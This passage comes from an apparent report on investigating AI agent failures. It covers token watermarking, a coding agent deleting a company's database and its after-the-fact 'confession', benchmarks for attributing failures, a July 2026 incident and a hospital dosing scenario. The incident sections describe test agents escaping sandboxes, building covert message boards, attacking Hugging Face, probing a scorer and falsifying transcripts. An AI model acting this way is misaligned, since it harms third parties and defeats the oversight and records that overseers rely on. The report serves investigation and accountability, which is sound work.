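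In tests on groups of four to six agents arranged in chains, stars and trees, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which had only the plain text, got fewer than a third right. Two existing watermarking schemes did nearly as well as the new method, with 74% to 84%, so much of the benefit comes from embedding any signal. A statistical technique that compares the text with a profile of each agent, and needs no embedded signal, got 73% to 77% right. The method did not measurably reduce the agents' accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

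Knowing which agent wrote a passage doesn't establish which agent caused a failure, and results for identifying the cause are much weaker. The test used Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) published in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Nian, Cao and colleagues removed every agent's name from the transcripts, used the embedded signal to restore the names, and asked a model which agent was to blame. The model was right in 21.51% to 24.45% of cases, depending on how it read the transcript. Without the signal, it was right in 0% to 4.17%. The test almost guarantees this low baseline, because a model has little basis for identifying the responsible agent when the transcript calls every agent "Agent".

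With names intact, accuracy ranged from 33% to 54%, so the signal recovered roughly half of the accuracy lost when names were removed. This comparison may not be entirely fair, because the baseline figures for intact transcripts match, to two decimal places, those Zhang and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, while Nian, Cao and colleagues name the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as their judge. The signal also helped little in finding the step where the run went wrong. With names removed, accuracy on that task was between 4% and 15% with the signal and between 3% and 10% without it.

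The method helps after an incident only if someone set it up beforehand, every agent took part, and someone kept the keys. Adding the signal changes the model's token probabilities, so a hospital that rents a model would generally need the provider's help. Ordinary editing weakens the signal. Translating the text into French and back reduced token accuracy by less than 2.4 percentage points, but translating it into Chinese and back, or replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text, reduced it by more than 5 points. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the signal.

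The method would also be of little help to the safety officer. A medication order is only a few words long, probably too short for a 64-token window, and the signal would not show which stock message the agent read or which tools it called. The method is better suited to disputes over which vendor's agent wrote a particular claim in a long report.

### What a confession proves

An investigator can also ask the agent to explain its actions. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, an American company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* gives the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate area for testing. When its credentials did not match, it found a way into the systems of Railway, PocketOS's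 cloud provider, and deleted a storage volume in nine seconds. PocketOS's latest backups were on the same volume, and the newest copy the company could recover was three months old.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this and published its answer as a "written confession". In it, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying".

Investigators can check parts of this answer against other evidence. Railway's records should show the deletion and the credentials used for it. The agent also wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, and a complete trace would show whether it had opened the relevant pages. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes Crane as saying that the rules in the confession are consistent with Cursor's published system prompt and with his company's instructions for the project.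 If so, the agent had those rules in its input, but the prompt and instructions would show that without the confession.

The confession is much weaker evidence of why the agent acted. The agent wrote that it had decided to delete the volume to "fix" the mismatch, but it generated this explanation afterwards, from a conversation that by then included the deletion and Crane's request for an explanation. An explanation written after the event is even less reliable than a chain of thought. Unless the scaffold had kept the model's original reasoning, the model may have been inferring a motive from the transcript, as any other reader would. An investigator could test this by giving the same transcript to a different model and asking it to explain "its" behaviour. If that model produced a similar confession, the investigator would have good reason to think that the wording came from the transcript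 and the question.

An agent's confession also does not reliably show that it broke a rule, so investigators have to compare the rule with the recorded action themselves. One of the rules that HotHardware quotes forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a tool for managing versions of source code, but the agent deleted the volume through Railway's interface, not with a git command. Deleting a customer database without permission was plainly wrong, and other rules may have covered it, but this rule, as worded, did not.

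The agent also blames only itself in the quoted passages. Crane considered Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's, because Railway did not ask for confirmation before the deletion and stored backups on the volume they were meant to protect. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the confession describes a cognitive error and omits the system and contextual factors that made it so damaging. Most of the public account comes from Crane, who had an obvious interest in showing that his suppliers' safeguards had failed.

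### Causes that a full log leaves open

Investigators could have answered many of these questions with better records, but even with a complete log they would still have to work out which of perhaps a hundred steps caused the failure. Researchers call this task failure attribution, and Who&When was the first benchmark for it. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together, mostly on research questions that require searching the web. Of these failures, 126 came from systems assembled by an algorithm and 58 from Magentic-One, which experts designed by hand.

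Their definition of a cause is counterfactual. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, while leaving all earlier steps unchanged, would turn the failed run into a success. If several mistakes meet this test, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Three experts applied the definition by hand. They spent about 84 hours in total, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels before discussing them. Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to AI models. The best average accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for finding the decisive step, each achieved with a different method. When GPT-4o read a whole log at once, it did worse than random guessing at finding the decisive step.

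Models have improved considerably since then. Bakish and colleagues used one model to convert each log into a graph showing which earlier steps each step relied on. A second model traced the graph backwards from the failure and checked each link against the original log. The percentages below come from tests in which the model was not given the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Algorithm-built systems: agent | Algorithm-built systems: step | Hand-built system: agent | Hand-built system: step |
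|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once (2025) | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log at once (2026) | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| CHIEF, a rival graph method, with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.8 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 29.3 |
| Graph method of Bakish and colleagues, with Claude Opus 5 | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

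The results for the hand-built system matter more for hospitals and banks because its runs are longer and it is more like a real product. A step accuracy of 29.3% means 17 correct answers out of 58. A method that used GPT-4o, a much older model, reached the same figure, so better models have not yet helped much here. Bakish and colleagues also report that their method came within three steps of the cause in 84% of the algorithm-built cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems because those runs have at most ten steps, which is why Zhang and colleagues had declined to calculate such a figure.

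In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* claimed the best step accuracy on both parts of the benchmark. It treats CHIEF as the best earlier method, but Bakish and colleagues had already surpassed CHIEF on the algorithm-built systems.

Models are better at identifying which agent caused a failure than at finding the step where it went wrong. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.77% of the hand-built cases but the right step in only 6.90%. A model can therefore blame the right agent for something that did not cause the failure. If the hospital relied on such a verdict, it might ask the agent's vendor to repair the wrong component.

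The contents of the log affect these results as much as the choice of method. Chen and colleagues removed fields from their 220 traces and repeated the analysis. With complete traces and the correct answer to the task, their AI investigator named the right component in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Removing the inputs to each step lowered these figures to 56% and 19%, and also removing the descriptions of the system and its configuration lowered them to 54% and 17%. This is the most direct measurement of how missing records affect an investigation. Most of the drop came from removing the inputs, which OpenClaw, the personal assistant in Gruber and Hilgert's study, doesn't save. Chen and colleagues also judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer with only the agents' outputs could not reliably find the cause.

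The arrangement of the log also matters. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, the older Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy on the algorithm-built systems rose from 20.63% to 48.41%. Claude Opus 5 gained only 2.4 percentage points, so a stronger model can apparently infer most of this structure without the grouping.

Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several defensible causes and that benchmarks with a single correct answer make models look worse than they are. The experts' uncertainty supports this, as does the fact that two leading benchmarks define the cause differently. Suppose the hospital's agent misreads a stock message at step 3, and a second agent that checks doses misses the error at step 5. Under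 Zhang and colleagues' definition, the cause is step 3, the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would choose step 5, because the run was recoverable until the checker failed. If different companies supplied the two agents, which one the hospital blames could depend on the definition it uses, and more logging would not resolve the disagreement.

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by causing the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset of 12,326 failed runs. The dataset's creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so they know what caused each failure. But a real accident may have several causes, and methods that find a single planted error may do less well on it.

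For now, an automated verdict on a single incident gives the investigator a place to start reading. Automated verdicts can be more useful when they are combined across many incidents. On the hand-built system, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified which agent caused the most failures overall, even though they were wrong about most individual steps. A bank with hundreds of failed payments could use such a tally to decide which component to repair first, but the hospital needs to know what happened in a single run involving one patient.

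## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and its investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident led to the most fully documented investigation of AI agents so far. It concerned a laboratory test, not a hospital or a bank. The investigators had the agents' full reasoning and other evidence a hospital's safety officer would probably never see, but they still could not answer several basic questions.

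### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, environments meant to be cut off from the internet and from each other. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests to measure the models' full ability. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident.

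Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They could install software from an internal package store called Artifactory, and discovered they could also use it to leave messages for one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

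The agents reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory and found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online. Between July 11 and July 13, they used these credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's software. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

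### What Hugging Face could recover

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, shows how much the company knew about the attack before anyone had identified the attacker. It had a log of more than 17,000 events, which let it reconstruct the order of the attack, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It also stated that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish.

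The log did not identify the model or its owner. Hugging Face suggested that the attacker might be using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one without safeguards. The main model turned out to be neither, since nobody outside OpenAI had access to it.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what they said would usually take days. A hospital or bank investigating an attack could face the same problem and may not have a suitable model ready.

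On July 27 Hugging Face published a longer technical timeline. It covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, most of them on a single day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. According to a passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face recovered these records from logs on a code sandbox that the attacking agent had used. These logs provided some of the best evidence, but the total includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

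The company's reassuring findings have similar limits. It found no bulk extraction of its databases, but this finding covers only the nodes and logs it examined. As Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the finding does not mean that nothing left the environment.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach as a worried customer, wanting to know whether the attacker had reached its data. OpenAI's report dates this contact to July 17, the day after the disclosure, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts it on July 16.

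On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving Artifactory. Staff linked the activity to an ExploitGym run but saw no connection with Hugging Face at that point. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account.

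The attribution therefore depended on the credentials, server address and storage account that appeared in both companies' evidence. A week after Hugging Face cut off the attack, neither company had made the connection from its own records. In the earlier hospital example, the safety officer would similarly need an identifier that appeared in both the hospital's log and the pharmacy's, such as an order number.

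OpenAI had also missed several earlier chances to notice what its agents were doing. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 5, after heavy use by agents had made Artifactory unavailable, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They repaired it and restarted the cyber tests two days later. In its report, OpenAI said that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not recognize the message board's significance at the time, and acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The relevant records existed and staff had read some of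 them, so more logging would not have solved this problem.

OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the repair, a switch to a new copy of Artifactory on July 6, had also erased the messages on the earlier board. OpenAI's own report says that it preserved the old system's storage, so copies may survive. But Wijk and colleagues saw no messages from June 26 to July 6 and only one transcript from before the switch, and they had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps.

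### What OpenAI's logs added

The most important new evidence was the agents' own messages and their chains of thought. These changed the explanation of the attack.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main aim at Hugging Face was to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report describes the motive in much the same way. But Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they had little need for stolen answers. The agents had also read the research paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for records of other test runs that might reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and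 the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the flags they already had.

Hugging Face could hardly have discovered this from its log, because an agent does much the same thing whether it downloads test data to copy the answers or to study the scoring. Chains of thought are uncertain evidence of motive, but here the agents' messages to each other and their repeated experiments on the scorer support them. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is therefore better supported than the other two, even though both companies' accounts agree.

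OpenAI's records also contained evidence about system factors, particularly the models' training. The company reports that cheating became more frequent during the training runs that contributed to the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for it. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI believes that training models to work with other agents through an official tool also made them more likely to improvise their own channels. These explanations are plausible, but they come only from OpenAI, because Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

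### Three visits to OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They accepted no payment from OpenAI apart from free model use worth about $400,000. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth.

The original plan was for two days. The visits were extended because the investigators kept finding that they lacked important data.

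| Visit | Evidence available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 message board entries, then about 200 more transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries | A draft that drew no confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time and more access to researchers | A better account of the agents' reasoning, but the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity |
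| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts in total | A detailed sequence of events, and the discovery that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit it used a simpler search for any ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that mentioned the main message board. Wijk and colleagues could check what this search would include, which they could not easily do with the earlier selection. If they had stopped after the second visit, their report would have missed the falsified entries.

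To test whether the final set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action in 93 cases. For six more, they found an agent that had probably written the message, or the script that sent it, but not the action itself. They found no author for the last one. They conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts preserve a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the second figure could be as low as about 86% at the 95% confidence level. Some activity is missing because the agents' sandboxes occasionally reset and erased the most recent part of a transcript, and because other transcripts end early.

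Wijk and colleagues had to request each dataset from OpenAI because they could not take data directly from its systems. They also had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented the investigators from replaying any of those runs to see what would have changed the outcome.

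### Reconstructed times and counts

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not recover these in the time available, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by running a command that displays the date, and spaced the other actions evenly between these points.

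They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each one from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to occur close together, so most of the test cases were easy. Where a transcript contains few known times, the estimates could be wrong by hours. The worst error in the test was about nine hours.

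Wijk and colleagues' times for the main events closely match those in OpenAI's separate table. They put the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at about 9:40 on July 10, compared with 9:41 in OpenAI's table, and the first command run on a Hugging Face server at about 16:00 on July 11, compared with 16:07.

It is less clear when the message board started. OpenAI's table lists the first message on the rebuilt system, written by creating a directory, at 16:01 on July 8. Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the main board, which used the same method, to about 23:00. But they also say the agent that started the board created test directories about seven hours earlier. If the 16:01 entry was one of those tests, the log recorded the action correctly, but only the agent's reasoning could show whether it was a message.

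The number of messages is also an estimate. Most of the 1.2 million entries on the board are fragments of files that agents split up to fit the space available. Wijk and colleagues used automated rules to identify 5,855 files and sort the other messages by type, which left 81,751 entries unclassified. They could decode only 4,489 of the files because the rest were incomplete or corrupted. Their report gives the number of individual messages as about 63,000 in one place, but the categories in its table add up to about 70,700. The headline figure of "over 70,000 messages and files" is consistent with either count once the unclassified messages are considered, but it is approximate. The figure of 700 attackers is also an estimate, based on an AI model's classification of the transcripts.

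### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of the set, contained falsified tool calls. These showed commands the agent had not run or results its commands had not produced. The agents had developed the technique to deceive a scorer they imagined was checking their work. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent said it tampered with a transcript to deceive humans.

All the examples of falsification the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise, such as a command whose output was obviously a placeholder. This is reassuring for the overall account of the attack. But obvious falsification is easier to find than careful falsification, and their automated search missed several cases they knew about from other evidence, so they expect the true number to be somewhat higher. They looked for subtler or more extensive tampering and found none, but could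 not rule it out.

OpenAI's report seems to contradict Wijk and colleagues, who found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both accounts could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts, or if OpenAI was describing different runs, but neither report explains the discrepancy. An investigator would need to know which log is authoritative and whether anyone has compared the two.

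Agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier parts of their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues saw no successful attempt, but a sandbox reset could have erased the evidence of one. Agents could also have altered the message board, because OpenAI copied it on July 20, a day after they had gained administrator control of the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think important changes are unlikely, because they saw little reason for agents to make them and no successful deletions in the transcripts. But they had no transcripts of the later break-in, so they could not check.

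The agents' own message board was an unreliable record because anyone could post to it under any name. On July 13, after a case of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day 19 of them had signed 429 messages. One agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Signatures would likewise give the hospital's investigators little protection if nobody checked them.

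### Using a suspect to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked what they could by hand but often had to accept the agents' results. They say an investigation of this size would have been impossible in that time without AI.

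They also describe the errors in detail. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Such errors are more worrying than random ones because they all make the agent's conduct look better than it was.

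GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues never caught it lying in its analysis, but they could not rule out that it had, and doubted they would have noticed. They also worried that reading transcripts full of agents helping one another might encourage it to do the same. Hugging Face's analysis avoided this conflict because it used GLM-5.2, a model from a different developer. Having an unrelated model repeat a sample of the classifications would be an easy check, if OpenAI allowed another company's model to read the transcripts or ran an openly available one itself.

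### Was the inquiry too restricted?

OpenAI faced pressure to explain itself well before the inquiry ended. It had contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page timeline in July but added only a seven-point update of its own, and Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives wanted more information.

The inquiry answered only some of their questions. OpenAI set the period under review, June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. It also excluded the message boards that agents had used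 during training since May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

The strongest argument against these limits is that OpenAI's own report describes important events outside them. Outside investigators who could examine only the agents' behaviour could not ask why staff let the June run continue or why the tests resumed on July 7. Wijk and colleagues had earlier published a description of what an independent investigation of this kind could cover. By their own account, the inquiry left out three of the topics in that description: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

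OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public. It limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and withheld details of how the models were trained and how often sandboxes reset. In return, Wijk and colleagues could describe the terms of the inquiry and state publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement. They say it had not, but readers still cannot judge the deletions that the report does acknowledge.

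Wijk and colleagues defend the inquiry as an excellent precedent. They point out that OpenAI gave them access while its own investigation was still under way, invited them back twice and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. In a note to their report, they also admit that their wish not to discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

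OpenAI explains the dates by saying that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. It also says that it has examined the incident outside its technical report. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees its safety practices. A separate review of how it responds to such incidents was continuing in August.

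These replies justify the inquiry as a study of what the agents did, but they do not replace an independent account of OpenAI's conduct, because OpenAI chose or controls each of the other reviews. In a comparable hospital inquiry, investigators could read everything the prescribing agent wrote but could not ask why nobody had acted on a warning from the previous month.

### OpenAI's review of earlier runs

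After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of millions of earlier training and test runs for similar behaviour. The search covered the agents' actions, reasoning and final outputs. OpenAI found that the first file agents wrote to Artifactory in 2026 dated from April 20, and the first message from May 12, when an agent asked whether any other agent had a file it needed.

In one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common throughout, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. A simple count of incidents would have missed this change. Agents also tried to probe the surrounding systems more often as training went on.

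These findings were possible only because OpenAI had kept the records for months without knowing what it would need them for. They are probably incomplete. OpenAI says hindsight made it better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face attack, but a search designed around one incident may miss behaviour that looks different.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, and the same caution applies to it. The company says its current system, which examines agents' reasoning and actions while they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be correct, but OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what the agents had done. An alert also might not have prevented the breach, since staff received the June alert in time and let the run continue.

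## Investigating harm in healthcare

Hospitals investigate medication errors in a set order. Someone reports the error, the hospital secures the records, an investigator builds a timeline and analyses the causes, and the hospital informs the regulator and the patient. This process relies on records that staff make as they work. When an AI agent does part of the work, those records still exist, but they mostly describe what people did.

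Suppose the hospital in the blood thinner example has a second agent, which reviews overnight blood tests and drafts changes to patients' medication for a doctor to approve. A 78-year-old patient takes 125 micrograms a day of digoxin, a heart drug that the body clears through the kidneys. On Monday night a blood test shows that his kidney function has fallen sharply, so he needs a lower dose. At 6:10 on Tuesday morning the agent drafts an increase to 250 micrograms, and at 7:42 Dr Hale approves it. By Saturday the patient is vomiting, his pulse has dropped to 38 and his blood contains a toxic level of digoxin. The health record's only entry about the change reads "digoxin 250 micrograms daily, ordered by Dr Hale, Tuesday, 07:42".

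Nobody has falsified anything. Dr Hale did approve the order, but the entry has no place for the software that prepared it.

### The report and the evidence

A nurse files an incident report on Saturday afternoon. The form asks for the patient, drug, ward, time and a description. The chart names Dr Hale, so the nurse has no reason to mention an agent. Unless the form asks whether software drafted the order, the hospital may treat the event as Dr Hale's prescribing error and close the case after talking to her.

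Earlier warnings may be missing too. If doctors on other wards had already corrected several bad digoxin drafts, the safety officer would want to know, but a doctor who fixes a draft has no accident to report. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with devices in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*: doctors who find a tool unhelpful may ignore it, and nobody tells the manufacturer or the regulator. At the hospital, the rejected drafts would survive only in the agent's log.

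In a conventional case, the officer secures the evidence by exporting the chart and its access log, keeping the drug packaging and taking any equipment, such as an infusion pump, out of use with its settings intact. She can't set an AI agent aside in the same way, because it is still drafting orders for other patients and runs partly on other companies' servers. If the vendor corrects the fault overnight, the fix will protect those patients but may overwrite the version that made the error.

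She therefore has to contact several organisations on the first day. The hospital's IT department may have the scaffold's log and the approval records, the agent's vendor has the configuration and system prompt, and the model's provider may have a copy of the prompts and outputs. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, expects them to finish analysing a serious event within 45 business days, or about nine weeks. A provider that deletes its copy after 30 days will do so less than halfway through that period.

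The officer is more likely to find the health record's access log. The Security Rule under HIPAA requires hospitals to have hardware, software or procedures that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic patient data. The rule does not list the fields that these "audit controls" must capture, but an access log typically shows the user, the patient, the time and the type of action, such as viewing a result or signing an order. Hospitals use it mainly to catch staff who read patient files without a legitimate reason.

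Such a log would show that Dr Hale's account signed the order and, if the agent has its own account, that the agent read the chart at 6:10. If the agent reads charts through a connection that many of the hospital's programs share, the log may contain only that connection's name. If it uses Dr Hale's account, the log will show her reading the chart an hour and a half before she arrived at work. A hospital can satisfy the HIPAA duty with any of these arrangements and still be unable to identify which software drafted the dose.

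### Building the timeline

The officer builds a timeline from the records she has, matching entries from different systems by order number because the systems' clocks may differ. In this case, the agent shares an account called "interface".

| Time | Chart and access log | What only the agent's log or the approval software could add |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 22:15 | Laboratory files the new kidney result | Nothing |
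| Tuesday, 06:10 | "Interface" opens the chart | Which results the agent retrieved, what dose it drafted and what reason it gave |
| Tuesday, 07:41 | Dr Hale logs in | How many drafts were waiting for her |
| Tuesday, 07:42 | Dr Hale signs the order for 250 micrograms | What her screen displayed, and whether she edited the draft |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | Nurse gives the first higher dose | Nothing |
| Saturday, 14:20 | Laboratory reports a toxic digoxin level | Nothing |

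The chart is complete for people's actions and laboratory results, but it is missing the hour and a half in which a person or an AI agent chose the dose. Investigators can ask Dr Hale, but if she approved 30 drafts that morning, she may not remember this one.

### Notes drafted from deleted recordings

The officer next reads "kidney function and digoxin discussed" in Dr Hale's note of Tuesday's ward round. A doctor's note is normally good evidence of what she knew at the time, but Dr Hale uses an AI scribe, a tool that records conversations with patients and drafts notes for her to sign. About 30% of US doctors use one, according to *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (Oman Observer, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times). Research on scribes bears on how far an investigator can rely on a note, but it cannot establish how often agents fail, because a scribe takes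 no action beyond drafting notes.

Some of a scribe's errors are hard to spot because the note reads naturally. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that a scribe may attribute words to the wrong speaker, which can turn a doctor's question into a symptom the patient reported, or a relative's illness into the patient's own. The scribe may also record a symptom that the patient denied having. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* describes "hallucinated compliance", in which the scribe fills in a standard section of the note with something nobody discussed or did. If "kidney function and digoxin discussed" were an entry of this kind, the officer would credit Dr Hale with a check she never made.

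The recording could settle the matter. Physicians Practice (2026) points out that each visit produces an audio stream, an interim transcript, a draft note and metadata, all held by the vendor. But the vendor soon deletes the audio and the transcript. Oman Observer reports that UCLA Health keeps them for 14 days, while Microsoft stores files from its Dragon Copilot scribe for up to 90 days. Under UCLA's policy, the officer would have ten days left when the patient fell ill. An error in an outpatient's note might not harm anyone until long after the recording was deleted.

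IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog post summarising an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, reports that most US institutions delete the transcript once the doctor has finalised the note, mainly because a patient could use it in a malpractice suit. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, but the motive is plausible because a transcript that contradicts the note would help the patient's lawyer. A safety investigator needs to find the same contradiction.

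Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, warn that if a hospital destroys a recording before anyone has properly checked the transcript, doctors may have to rely on memory alone to find errors. Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, recognise the same trade-off between privacy and later checking, and note that scribe vendors follow no common retention standard. They suggest keeping the audio until the doctor has validated the transcript, or for a short fixed period, and keeping a transcript without the patient's name for longer. This would only partly help the officer. If the hospital kept the audio only until the doctor approved the transcript, it would have been deleted on Tuesday, four days before anyone had a reason to listen to it.

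Evidence on the quality of AI scribes' notes is mixed. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* tested six products and found at least one omission from each. Healthcare Dive reports a 2026 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which human graders rated notes from 11 commercial scribes significantly worse than notes written by people. In contrast, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments, and the scribe's averaged 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6 for the clinicians'. The scribe's notes gained most on organisation and thoroughness. They scored slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 out of 5 against 4.83), which matters most to an investigator, although a difference that small in 18 pairs may be chance.

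None of these results shows how many errors remain after a doctor reviews and signs the note. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* relied on doctors to audit random samples of their own notes. These doctors considered the tool safe as long as they checked every note. A doctor who missed an error when signing a note could easily miss it again in an audit, particularly without the recording.

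### Six explanations for one dose

The officer now has to explain why the patient received 250 micrograms, but the single line in the chart fits at least six explanations.

| Explanation | Entry that would test it |
|---|---|
| The agent received an old kidney result | The laboratory query's result, with the date of the blood sample |
| The agent received the new result and still chose too high a dose | The model's full input and output |
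| The agent drafted a safe dose and the ordering software changed it, for instance by filling in a default tablet strength | The arguments of the agent's tool call, and the order as the ordering software received it |
| Dr Hale changed a safe draft | The draft and the signed version, with any edits between them |
| The approval screen hid the old dose or the kidney result | A saved copy of what the screen displayed |
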